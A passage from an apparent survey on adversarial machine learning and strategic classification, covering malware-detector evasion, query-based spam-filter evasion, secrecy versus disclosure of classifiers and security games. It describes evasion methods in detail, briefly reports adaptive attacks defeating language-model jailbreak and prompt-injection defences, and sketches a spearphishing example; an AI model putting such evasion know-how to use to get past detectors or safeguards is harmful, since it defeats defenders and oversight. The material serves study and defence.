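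Their dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, without changing what the malicious apps did. It kept adding code until the detector classified the app as harmless. The attack succeeded on every app against both detectors, not counting apps on which the software for copying code crashed. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

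Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this was not much harder to do, because a single piece of copied code can switch on many features at once. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting features overestimates the protection.

Even without an attack, the hardened detector missed more malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330, or 90 per cent, and the hardened Sec-SVM detected 4,108, or 69 per cent. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps would install and start, but not that every function still worked. They also tested only detectors that inspect an app's code without running it, so a detector that observes the app's behaviour might do better.

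### Small changes to images

Research on image classifiers has relied heavily on one action set, all changes within a small distance ε. The minimax learner in adversarial training prepares for these changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers with this action set. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit.

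| Action space | Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A person must not be able to tell the result from the original | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving change | The original content must remain | Illegally streaming a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | It must look or sound genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise past security guards |
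| Content-constrained input | It must deliver some payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A person who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a wide border to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can write a new message instead of altering a given one. Papers on small changes often mention a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted the car to miss the sign could knock it over. They add that the distance between two images is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it produces a large distance.

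Gilmer and colleagues showed what the usual action set leaves out by attacking the best available defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence was a model trained to withstand any change of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When an attacker could change the background freely but had to leave the digit alone, the model's accuracy fell to zero. An attacker who knew nothing about the model and drew a line across the image at a random angle needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

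Some attackers can submit ordinary inputs, without changing them, until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his co-authors about how to weigh errors on ordinary inputs against errors under attack. He argues that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a model accordingly. In an example that the paper reproduces, one defended model is worth using only if attacks make up at least 7.1 per cent of cases. This calculation resembles the break-even calculation for the Nash spam filter, and it assumes that attackers stay within the chosen action set.

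Defenders of research on small changes value it as a controlled test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that the action set is highly limited and that robustness within it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But because the set is precisely defined, researchers can make claims that an experiment could refute. Carlini and colleagues also think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, which would make passing this test necessary for security.

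This argument is sound if the real attacker can make all the small changes and more, because the risk under the larger set is then at least as high. Someone who uploads an image file can alter every pixel, but someone who has to hold a printed picture up to a camera cannot control every pixel the camera records. A malware author likewise cannot adjust every feature of a program independently. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes the small-change attacker as too weak, because it faces artificial limits, and also too strong, because it has complete control over the input. A model that fails the test may be safe from an attacker without such control.

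### Attacks withheld from training

Preparing for one set of changes might still help a learner against others. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark to test this. It uses eight attacks, such as warping a photograph, covering it with snow or overlaying a wood-grain pattern, each tuned to mislead the model under test. Learners are not allowed to train on any of them. The main score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. The next table gives results from the benchmark's 2023 version, in percentages. Its last column is for the attack that reduced each model's accuracy most.

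| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Small changes | Average of eight attacks | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on small changes per pixel | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ViT-base, trained on small changes per pixel | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

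Training ResNet-50 on small changes helped it against attacks it had never seen, but it still got nine in ten of the attacked images wrong, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 22 percentage points. ConvNeXt-V2, a newer and larger network without such training, scored higher on the unforeseen attacks even though it failed completely against small changes. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to small changes is not necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks.

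This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because their score averages the eight attacks as if they were equally likely, whereas a real attacker could pick the most effective one. An attacker who chose the benchmark's JPEG attack, which alters an image in its compressed form, would defeat ConvNeXt-V2 every time. The benchmark therefore doesn't refute the claim by Carlini and colleagues that a model weak against small changes will also be weak against realistic attackers. Unlisted moves also remain a worry, because even the best model in the table got at most 14.2 per cent of images right under its worst attack.

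The same problem has arisen more recently with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defences, got past defences that had seemed to work against fixed sets of attacks. These defences were meant to stop jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2019 that testing a defence only against attacks not adapted to it is of very limited use.

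### The price of a longer list

A learner that doubts its list is complete can expand it to include more moves or larger changes. Kaufmann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 against changes of increasing total size and measured how this affected its ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under the eight unforeseen attacks.

| Size of changes in training | Ordinary accuracy | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
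| None | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |

The first step lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.0 points and gained 4.8 points against unforeseen attacks. The last lowered it by 6.7 points and gained only 1.7. Adding every conceivable move would not work either. If a spammer could turn its message into any text, it could send an exact copy of a legitimate email, and no filter could tell the two apart. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that a meaningful defence has to place some reasonable limits on the attacker.

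Knowledge of the domain can supply better limits, as the conserved features did for PDFs, but someone has to find those limits, and an attacker may find a way around them. For Windows malware, Incer and colleagues (2018) used a monotonic classifier, in which adding features can only make a program look more suspicious. An attacker therefore can't disguise malware by adding harmless code, the method that defeated both Android detectors. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, however, the classifier's designers had to select features by hand, it raised many false alarms, and detection fell by 13 per cent on average.

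The learner can also wait for new moves to appear and then train on them. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a significant advantage when the attacker goes first, because any attack produces examples for the defender to learn from. They praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to handle the deliberate misspellings spammers were already using. Monitoring for unusual inputs is a similar approach, but it works only until attackers adapt. Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors of altered images by designing new attacks to evade them.

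Waiting for real attacks lets each new one do damage before the learner retrains, and it may take many rounds. SL2013 needed ten rounds of retraining before EvadeML could no longer disguise any of the 40 training files, and EvadeML was still finding many new disguises after the first few rounds. Tong and colleagues could start each round whenever they liked, but a company that relies on real attacks has to suffer one before each round. Even then, its detector might be no better prepared for a different attack than the detectors retrained on EvadeML were for MalGAN.

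## Does the adversary see the model and respond to it optimally?

A learner could know all the adversary's costs and possible moves and still predict the wrong attack, because the adversary may not know which model it faces or may not find the best response to it. In the small game, for example, secretly installing the tolerant filter earned the provider 1 instead of 3. Most of the learners discussed so far rule out both problems by assuming that the adversary sees the finished model and minimises its own cost exactly.

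Brückner and colleagues thought it pessimistic to assume that the adversary sees the whole model. But even without a published description, a sender can learn about a filter by opening an account with the provider, sending messages to it and seeing which ones arrive.

### Learning a filter by testing it

Lowd and Meek worked out how much a sender can learn in this way. Their sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. It can submit any other message, but learns only whether the filter blocks it. The sender also has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and each unit of change to a feature of that message carries a fixed penalty. It wants the version with the lowest total penalty that gets through. It doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter to find one.

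A sender who doesn't know the filter's weights or threshold can still easily find the best disguise if the filter is linear and features can take any value. Suppose the filter blocks messages when 2x₁ + x₂ is above 4, and both features of the sender's ideal message are 2, which gives a score of 6. The sender tests different values of one feature at a time, halving the range with each test, so ten tests per feature narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand. The tests show that the message gets through if the first feature falls to 1 or the second falls to 0. If both features cost 1 per unit to change, the first change costs 1 and the second costs 2. No mixture of the two costs less than 1, so lowering the first feature to 1 is the best disguise.

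Lowd and Meek prove that a sender can get as close as it likes to the lowest cost, using a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The sender can also estimate the relative sizes of the filter's weights. A sender with squared-distance costs, like Brückner and Scheffer's, would then know which way to move its message and could find out how far by running more tests.

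Filters that record only whether a word is present are harder to learn. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete. The sender can still do well if every added or removed word costs the same:

1. It starts from the message that the filter delivers and lists the differences between that message and its ideal one.
2. It undoes the differences one at a time, keeping each step if the message still gets through.
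3. It then tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single new one, and repeats both kinds of step until neither works.

The result has at most twice as many changes as the best disguise. If it had more, the sender could have replaced two of its changes with a single change from the best disguise that lowers the score by more than both combined.

Lowd and Meek tested this method on two filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model (a form of logistic regression), trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated sender knew only a list of English words. The table covers two of the three word lists, with 1,000 runs per row.

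| Filter | Words the sender knew | Median changes | Median tests | Most tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

In more than half of the runs, the disguise's cost was at most 17 per cent above the minimum, and it was never more than 50 per cent above. These figures exclude runs in which the sender never found a word that changed the filter's decision (16.3 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent against the maximum entropy model). Lowd and Meek think a real sender could usually have overcome this by altering the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

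Ten thousand test messages are not many for the owner of a botnet, though a provider might notice an account that receives thousands of nearly identical emails. Lowd and Meek also say that their method was not designed to use few tests, and that a sender with some knowledge of filters would need far fewer. A more serious limitation is that the filter stayed the same throughout each search. They leave open whether what a sender learns would still help after the provider retrains the filter.

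*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to any classifier for which either the blocked inputs or the delivered ones form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The adversary again comes close to the lowest cost with polynomially many tests, without working out where the classifier's boundary lies. It can therefore respond almost as well as if it had seen the model.

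### When secrecy costs the learner

Secrecy at least makes the adversary's information harder to get and less accurate, but Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) found in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that it can hurt the learner. In their model, the learner chooses a classifier f that would withstand manipulation by people who know it, and then keeps f secret. Each person sees how f classified a sample of other people, fits an estimate f̂ to those decisions and responds to f̂. The "price of opacity" is the learner's error rate when people respond to f̂ minus its error rate when they respond to f. When this difference is positive, the learner would make fewer errors by publishing f.

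In the earlier bank example, good applicants start with a score of 1 and bad applicants with -1. Everyone can raise their score by up to 4, and the bank sets its threshold at 4. If the bank publishes the threshold, the good applicants reach it, the bad ones cannot, and the bank makes no mistakes. If the bank instead keeps the threshold secret and the applicants think it is 3.9, the good applicants raise their scores only to 3.9, and the bank rejects all of them. An overestimate of the same size would cause no mistakes, because the good applicants can also reach 4.1.

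Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which secrecy must backfire. Let E be the set of people for whom the classifier's decision depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂, and let e be the learner's error rate when everyone knows f. The price of opacity is positive if

P(E) > 2e

where P(E) is the share of the population in E. The proof is short. Secrecy changes the decisions only for people in E. Some of these decisions were wrong when f was public, and secrecy corrects them, but they cannot amount to more than e of the population. All the other changed decisions were right before and are now wrong, and they amount to at least P(E) - e. Secrecy therefore adds at least P(E) - 2e to the error rate. In the bank example, e is zero and E contains all the good applicants, so the price is the share of applicants who are good.

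The set E can be large even if people's estimate of the classifier is nearly perfect. Ghalme and colleagues simulated a population whose single feature followed a standard normal distribution, with everyone above zero qualified. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when each person saw only a few past decisions. It levelled off at about 0.3 once they saw around 100, even though their estimates were already almost free of errors at about 30. People could raise their feature by up to 2, so the learner had to put its threshold near 2 to keep out the unqualified. About 48 per cent of the population lay between 0 and 2 and had to move up to be accepted. Anyone who underestimated the threshold, even slightly, stopped just short of it, which is probably why better estimates didn't bring the price down further.

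They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another, and simulated applicants who could alter six features, such as their available credit. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. When applicants saw few decisions, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public rule would have approved. The labels were Prosper's risk scores, so the experiment does not show how many of these people would have repaid.

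The price of opacity applies to a learner that hides its classifier but expects people to respond as if they knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a learner that knows how people estimate the classifier can train against those estimates instead, with the usual guarantees of learning theory. A bank rarely knows this, and hiding its rule from applicants makes their behaviour harder for it to predict.

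### Telling people part of the rule

A learner can also disclose only partial information about its classifier. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that applicants share a prior over the classifiers the learner might be using. The learner can narrow this prior by announcing a set of classifiers that contains the real one. For example, a lender might say it does not consider collateral, and a technology company might tell candidates that the interview will cover binary trees. Each applicant then weighs the chance of being accepted against the cost of changing.

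In one of their examples, applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and those with at least 1.9 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score reduces the applicant's payoff by the size of the increase. The learner uses a threshold of 2, the best choice if it publishes the rule. Everyone above 1 then moves up to 2, so the learner wrongly accepts everyone between 1 and 1.9, and its accuracy is 55 per cent.

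Now suppose the applicants know only that the threshold is 1.8 with 90 per cent probability and 2 with 10 per cent probability. An applicant below 1.8 might move up to 1.8, but going on to 2 would cost another 0.2 and raise the chance of acceptance by only 0.1. An applicant already at 1.8 or above also gains only 0.1 by moving to 2, so the move is worthwhile only from above 1.9. The qualified applicants therefore move to 2, nobody else does, and the learner's accuracy is 100 per cent.

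This depends heavily on what the applicants believe. If they thought the two thresholds equally likely, going from 1.8 to 2 would raise their chance of acceptance by 0.5, so everyone above 1 would do it and accuracy would return to 55 per cent. The learner therefore has to know the applicants' prior as well as their costs to decide what to reveal. Even then, finding the best set to announce is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, though Cohen and colleagues give an efficient method for uniform ones.

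### Applicants and attackers

The case against secrecy depends on there being honest people who need to change their features to be accepted. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the learner would accept everyone in E under a public rule and reject them under a secret one, so in their model secrecy never causes anyone extra to be accepted. If everyone in E is an attacker, every decision that secrecy changes becomes a correct rejection, and the price of opacity cannot be positive. They do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their results. It suggests that the advice to publish does not apply to a learner whose only strategic opponents are attackers.

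Cohen and colleagues similarly prove that when people differ only in a single score and the learner uses a threshold, hiding the rule never leads to more wrongful acceptances than publishing it, while publishing it leads to the fewest wrongful rejections. A learner therefore has a reason to hide its rule if missed attacks are the main concern, and to publish it if turning away honest people is. In some cases, though, a partial announcement limits wrongful acceptances better than either full secrecy or full disclosure.

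Spam filtering has elements of both situations. An honest publisher who rewords a newsletter to get past a secret filter can misjudge the filter in the same way as a loan applicant. The publisher may also know less about the filter than a spammer, who can send 10,000 test messages. Few honest senders would think of doing so, and a loan applicant usually gets one decision at a time. As attackers learn how a model works, keeping it secret may mainly confuse honest people.

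Both models also assume that the learner cares only about the accuracy of its decisions. In the small game, by contrast, the sender's disguise itself harms the provider, whichever filter is running. This is why secrecy hurts the provider there even though the sender is hostile, and why such a provider should announce the tolerant filter.

### Guards and targets

Sometimes a defender can choose the same strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. The clearest results come from security games, in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker picks one target to attack. Guarding a target more often always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. ARMOR, a program based on such games, schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and a similar program, IRIS, assigns air marshals to American flights. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in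 *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, asked when the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy.

Suppose one guard has to protect an airport terminal and a car park. An attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the unguarded terminal, 1 at the unguarded car park and nothing where the guard is present. If the guard spends 75 per cent of the time at the terminal, an attack on either target is worth 0.75 on average. Any other split makes one target worth more. The 75 per cent split is the defender's best commitment if the attacker watches and her equilibrium strategy if he does not, so she doesn't need to know whether he watches.

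Suppose a commitment gives the attacker a higher payoff than the minimum the defender could hold him to. She could then guard all of his favourite targets slightly more often while they remain his favourites, and she would be better off whichever one he attacked. Her best commitment must therefore hold him to the minimum. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the strategies that do this are exactly her Nash strategies. They also prove that any of her Nash strategies forms an equilibrium with any of his, so she loses nothing if they aim for different equilibria.

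The argument requires that a guard who can cover several targets at once can also cover only some of them, because otherwise the defender cannot adjust the protection of each target separately. Airport checkpoints meet this condition because each covers a single target, but air marshals do not, because they cannot skip flights within a tour.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the condition fails. One marshal must cover either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4. An attack on flight 3 or 4 is never worth more than 1 to the attacker. The payoffs for flights 1 and 2 are as follows.

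| | Flight 1, guarded | Flight 1, unguarded | Flight 2, guarded | Flight 2, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Defender | 10 | 9 | -2 | -3 |

If the defender covers the first pair half the time and the attacker knows it, flights 1 and 2 are each worth 3.5 to him. Assuming he breaks the tie in her favour, he attacks flight 1 and she gets 9.5. If he cannot observe her, he expects her to cover the first pair all the time, because she has no reason to protect flights that nobody would attack, and so he attacks flight 2. She then gets -2 if she does cover the first pair all the time and -2.5 if she covers it half the time. In this example, committing to half-time coverage gains her 11.5 if he is watching and loses her 0.5 if he is not, so it is worthwhile if the chance that he is watching is above about 4 per cent.

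In experiments by Korzhyk and colleagues, the best commitment was nearly always a Nash strategy, even without the condition. This was no longer true when the attacker could hit several targets at once, as a spammer does by sending many messages.

These results about guard schedules do not transfer directly to spam filters. Roussillon and Loiseau's randomised fraud detector has a similar property, because its equilibrium strategy guarantees the bank's average payoff whatever the fraudsters know. The regression games lack this property. In the penalised one-feature game, the best commitment was a weight of about 0.64 and the Nash weight was 1, so the learner has to judge whether the adversary can see its model.

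### Attackers who make mistakes

An adversary that sees the model may still respond to it badly. The usual way to describe this is quantal response, in which the adversary chooses better actions more often but not always. If action j gives the adversary a payoff of Uⱼ, it chooses j with probability

exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

The sum runs over all of the adversary's actions, and λ measures how sensitive the adversary is to differences in payoff. When λ is 0, the adversary picks at random. As λ grows, its behaviour approaches a best response.

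In the small game, a sender who faces the tolerant filter gets 1 for writing plainly and 0 for disguise. The sender writes plainly with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent, when λ = 1, and 95 per cent when λ = 3. The table shows the provider's average payoff from each filter and from the best random mixture of the two.

| λ | Tolerant filter | Strict filter | Best share of strict filtering | Payoff from that share |
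|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 100% | 2.54 |
| 3 | 2.91 | 2.09 | 12% | 2.93 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 32% | 3.27 |
| Best response | 3.00 | 2.00 | just under 50% | almost 3.50 |

The tolerant filter is better than the strict one only if λ is above about 1.1, where the sender picks the wrong column one time in four. The best mixture against a perfect sender is also a poor choice against an imperfect one. When the provider applies the strict filter to half of all messages, the sender's two options are worth the same to it, so it chooses evenly between them and the provider gets 2.5 at any finite λ. Against a sender that makes mistakes, the provider has to make the response it wants clearly better for the sender than the alternative.

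Quantal response also requires the learner to estimate how consistent the adversary is, measured by λ, on top of guessing its costs. The value of λ has meaning only relative to the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

Pita and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, designed a defence against human attackers who misjudge what they see. They assume that people who have watched a defender only a little lean towards thinking every option is equally likely. An attacker whose estimate is halfway between the true probabilities and an even split would think the guard is at the terminal 62.5 per cent of the time, instead of 75 per cent. He would then value an attack on the terminal at 1.125 and one on the car park at 0.625, so he would attack the terminal, although the true probabilities make the two equally attractive. Pita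 and colleagues also allow the attacker to choose any target almost as good as his best one, and prepare for whichever of these would hurt the defender most.

They tested several defence strategies on 218 people, who played 2,960 games as the attacker. The games had four sets of payoffs modelled on the Los Angeles airport system, and the players had four different amounts of information about the defender's strategy. The strategy that combined both ideas earned the defender significantly more than the existing methods. This is good evidence that people in such games do not respond optimally and that a defender can do better by allowing for this. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, who have more at stake and more time to plan than the volunteers.

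The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses records of past patrols to predict where poachers will set snares and to plan patrol routes. In field tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, rangers patrolled areas with different levels of predicted risk and found more signs of poaching where the predicted risk was higher (Xu et al., 2020). The tests support the system's forecasts, but they did not test the leader-follower model, because they did not establish whether poachers watched the patrols, or whether the new routes reduced poaching or only moved it.

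### What attackers of machine learning systems do

Evidence also suggests that people who attack deployed models rarely compute a best response. Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) argue this in a position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They report from three industry case studies that attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose.

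Similarly, Lowd and Meek note that spammers often add unrelated sentences or whole paragraphs to their messages. The simulated senders in their experiment usually needed between 10 and 34 changes to get past the filter. Real spammers thus change their messages in the direction that the models predict, but probably by much more than a sender that knew the filter would.

Simple tactics can still be optimal if the adversary's effort counts as a cost. Suppose a fraudster can spend an hour on a trick that gets 80 per cent of their fake web pages past a detector, or a month on an attack that gets 95 per cent past. The trick is the better choice for most fraudsters. If the learner's cost function includes the changes to the data but not the work of finding them, the learner would prepare for the month-long attack. It might then do badly against the trick, particularly if the trick uses an action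 missing from the learner's model.

Case studies are also biased, because they cover only attacks that someone noticed. An attacker who responds well to a detector is less likely to appear in its owner's records, so industry cases show what less careful attackers have been doing. The strongest adaptive attacks in the literature, such as those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, came from researchers who set out to break particular defences, and they show what a determined adversary could do. An attacker may also respond badly on purpose, to mislead a learner that observes its responses.

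### Players who act on conjectures

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) drops both assumptions and describes players who reason through large language models. The leader writes a prompt, which a language model turns into a message. The follower reads the message and writes its own prompt, from which another language model produces a decision. The prompts can describe how a player thinks, including biases and inattention.

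The leader doesn't know how the follower reasons, so it works with a conjecture, which is a model of how the follower responds to each message. Zhu defines an equilibrium by two conditions:

1. The leader's prompt gives it the highest expected payoff if the conjecture is right.
2. Among all the conjectures that the leader considers, this one is closest to the follower's actual behaviour, averaged over the messages that the leader's prompt produces. Zhu measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

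Under the second condition, the leader's conjecture can remain wrong because it is tested only on messages the leader sends. For example, a fraudster who believes that professors ignore informal emails will send only formal ones and never learn that informal ones work better. The follower is less limited than it first appears, because it still picks the prompt with the highest expected payoff. Its mistakes can come only from what its language model does with that prompt.

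Zhu illustrates the idea with spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for one particular person. Here the attacker is the leader. It sends a professor an email that appears to come from the US National Science Foundation and demands a revised document by 5 pm. The attacker's model produces this email with a probability of 0.94, and the professor clicks on the link with a probability of 0.27, so the attack succeeds about 25 per cent of the time. (This counts the other 6 per cent of messages as certain failures.)

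Zhu assumed these probabilities for illustration and did not run the game on a language model or test it on people, so the 25 per cent is not an estimate of how often such attacks work. To use the framework, a defender would have to measure how people or models respond to real messages, and those messages would have to vary enough to expose a wrong conjecture.

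## Can the learner find out the adversary's costs by watching its attacks?

A learner that can deploy one model after another can work out which costs would explain the adversary's response to each, so it does not have to rely on a prior or prepare for the worst case. For example, in the one-feature least-squares game, the adversary wants a prediction of 0. If the learner deploys a weight of 1 and the adversary lowers the feature from 1 to 0.8, the cost parameter γ must be 4, because the adversary's best response is γ/(γ + 1).

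This calculation assumes that the learner knows the feature's original value, the adversary's target and the form of its cost function, and that the adversary responds optimally. If the learner is also unsure of the target, a price of 1 and a target of 0.6 fit the fall to 0.8 as well as the original explanation does. The learner can tell the two explanations apart only by trying another weight. With a weight of 2, the feature falls to 0.5 under the original explanation and to 0.44 under the new one.

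In *Adaptive learning in two-player Stackelberg games with application to network security*, Yang, Poovendran and Hespanha (2021) prove a general version of this. Their leader knows the form of the follower's response function but not its parameters. The leader's forecasts of its own cost come within any chosen error in finite time, but its parameter estimates are guaranteed to do so only if its actions vary enough, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. A learner that settles on one model can therefore predict the attacks on that model well and still be wrong about the adversary's costs.

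### Mapping the follower's preferences

When the follower has only a few possible actions, the learner doesn't need a formula for the follower's costs. In the small game, the provider can announce the share of messages that will face the strict filter and see whether the sender disguises its messages. If it does, the provider tries a lower share, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. Ten tests locate the share at which the sender switches tactics to within a thousandth. With the original payoffs this switching point is one half, so the provider chooses a share just below it and gets almost 3.5. The provider needs only the switching point to do this, and never learns what the sender earns from either tactic.

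Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, use the same small game as their first example and extend the idea to any finite number of actions. The follower's average payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities, so the commitments that induce a given response form a convex region with flat sides. The leader learns the map of these regions as follows:

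1. It tests random commitments until it has a point in every region.
2. It finds the boundaries between regions by halving the lines between such points.
3. It solves a linear program for the best commitment in each region and picks the best of these.

The random tests are the weak part of the method because they rarely hit small regions. Suppose the leader has two actions, and the follower prefers a particular response only when the leader plays the first action with probability between 0.300 and 0.301. A random test lands in that region one time in a thousand. If the follower gives one response below the region and another above it, a binary search from 0 to 1 lands inside on the eighth test.

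Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, therefore search systematically. If the follower gives the same response at every corner of a region, convexity guarantees the same response everywhere inside, so the leader only has to check the corners. This works well when either player has few actions. When both have many, the number of corners can grow exponentially, and they prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case.

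In the hard example, one of the follower's responses gives the leader a large payoff, but the follower chooses it only if the leader spreads its probability almost evenly over one particular half of the leader's actions. The leader knows everything about the game except which half. Each test can check only one possible half, and there are 184,756 possible halves with 20 actions and about 138 billion with 40.

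Security games have a structure that prevents this, because a target's appeal to the attacker depends only on how often the defender guards it. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) was the first to show that a polynomial number of tests is enough. Peng and colleagues reduced the number by observing that if the attacker ignores a target when it is unguarded, he would also ignore it when it is guarded. One test with all the undiscovered targets unguarded therefore shows whether any of them matters. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number further.

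The table shows how the number of tests grows. It omits constant factors, and the last three rows also omit logarithmic factors. The leader has m actions and the follower has n. In security games, n is the number of targets. L is the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs, and V is the smallest region's share of all commitments.

| Method | Game | Growth in the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
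| Letchford and colleagues | Any finite game | (n log n)/V + mn²L |
| Peng and colleagues | Any finite game | mn²L + number of corners |
| Blum and colleagues | Security game | n^6.5 L |
| Peng and colleagues | Security game | n³L |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | Security game | n |

With ten targets, n^6.5 is about 3.2 million and n³ is 1,000. All of these methods work only if the regions are at least some minimum size. Blum and colleagues point out that if an attacker chooses the one harmless target only when the guards are divided in one exact way, the defender cannot expect to find that division by testing.

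### What mistakes reveal

An adversary that makes mistakes can reveal more than one that never does. A perfectly rational sender that faces the tolerant filter a hundred times writes plainly every time, so the provider learns only that it prefers plain writing. A sender that follows quantal response with λ = 3 writes plainly 95 per cent of the time if doing so is worth 1 to it, and 82 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.5. The provider can therefore estimate the payoff from the frequency. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier work by Haghtalab and others used this to show that a defender can learn such an attacker's payoffs from many responses to only three sufficiently different strategies.

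Some commitments reveal more about the follower than others. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader chooses the action with the highest Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the follower's responses depend on the unknown parameter. The next table applies this method to the small game with λ = 3. The provider wants to know what plain writing under a tolerant filter is worth to the sender, and the true value is 1.

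| Share of strict filtering | Information per round | Provider's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 2.91 |
| 12% | 0.59 | 2.93 |
| 32% | 0.79 | 2.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.09 |

A provider that always runs the strict filter learns nothing about this payoff, because the sender never has a chance to earn it. The most informative share is about 32 per cent, but it leaves the provider 0.12 per round worse off than the most profitable share. Chen, Lei and colleagues' second algorithm weighs information against the leader's own costs. They prove that, for quadratic costs, it approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium as the number of rounds grows, and in their simulations it did so faster than a leader that did not explore. The leader still has to know the form of the follower's cost function and the value of λ.

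### Attackers who change from round to round

A provider usually faces more than one sender. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, let an opponent choose any sequence of attackers from a list of types that the defender knows. The defender cannot hope to learn one attacker's preferences and then stop, so they judge it by its regret:

regret = total payoff of the best fixed commitment in hindsight - the defender's total payoff

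The first total accounts for how each attacker would have responded to the fixed commitment. Suppose the provider runs the strict filter for 100 rounds. It faces the type of sender that can write plainly without losing its web host in 40 rounds, and the type that cannot in the other 60. The provider gets a total of 200. If it had applied the strict filter to just under half of all messages, the first type would have written plainly and the second would have used disguise. The provider would then have gotten almost 230, so its regret is about 30.

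If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, Balcan and colleagues' algorithm has a regret bound that grows as √T over T rounds. If the defender sees only which target the attacker chose, the bound grows as T^(2/3). Average regret per round goes to zero in both cases, but going from 100 rounds to 10,000 divides the bound on that average by 10 in the first case and by about 4.6 in the second. Knowing the type helps because the defender can then work out how that attacker would have responded to every other commitment.

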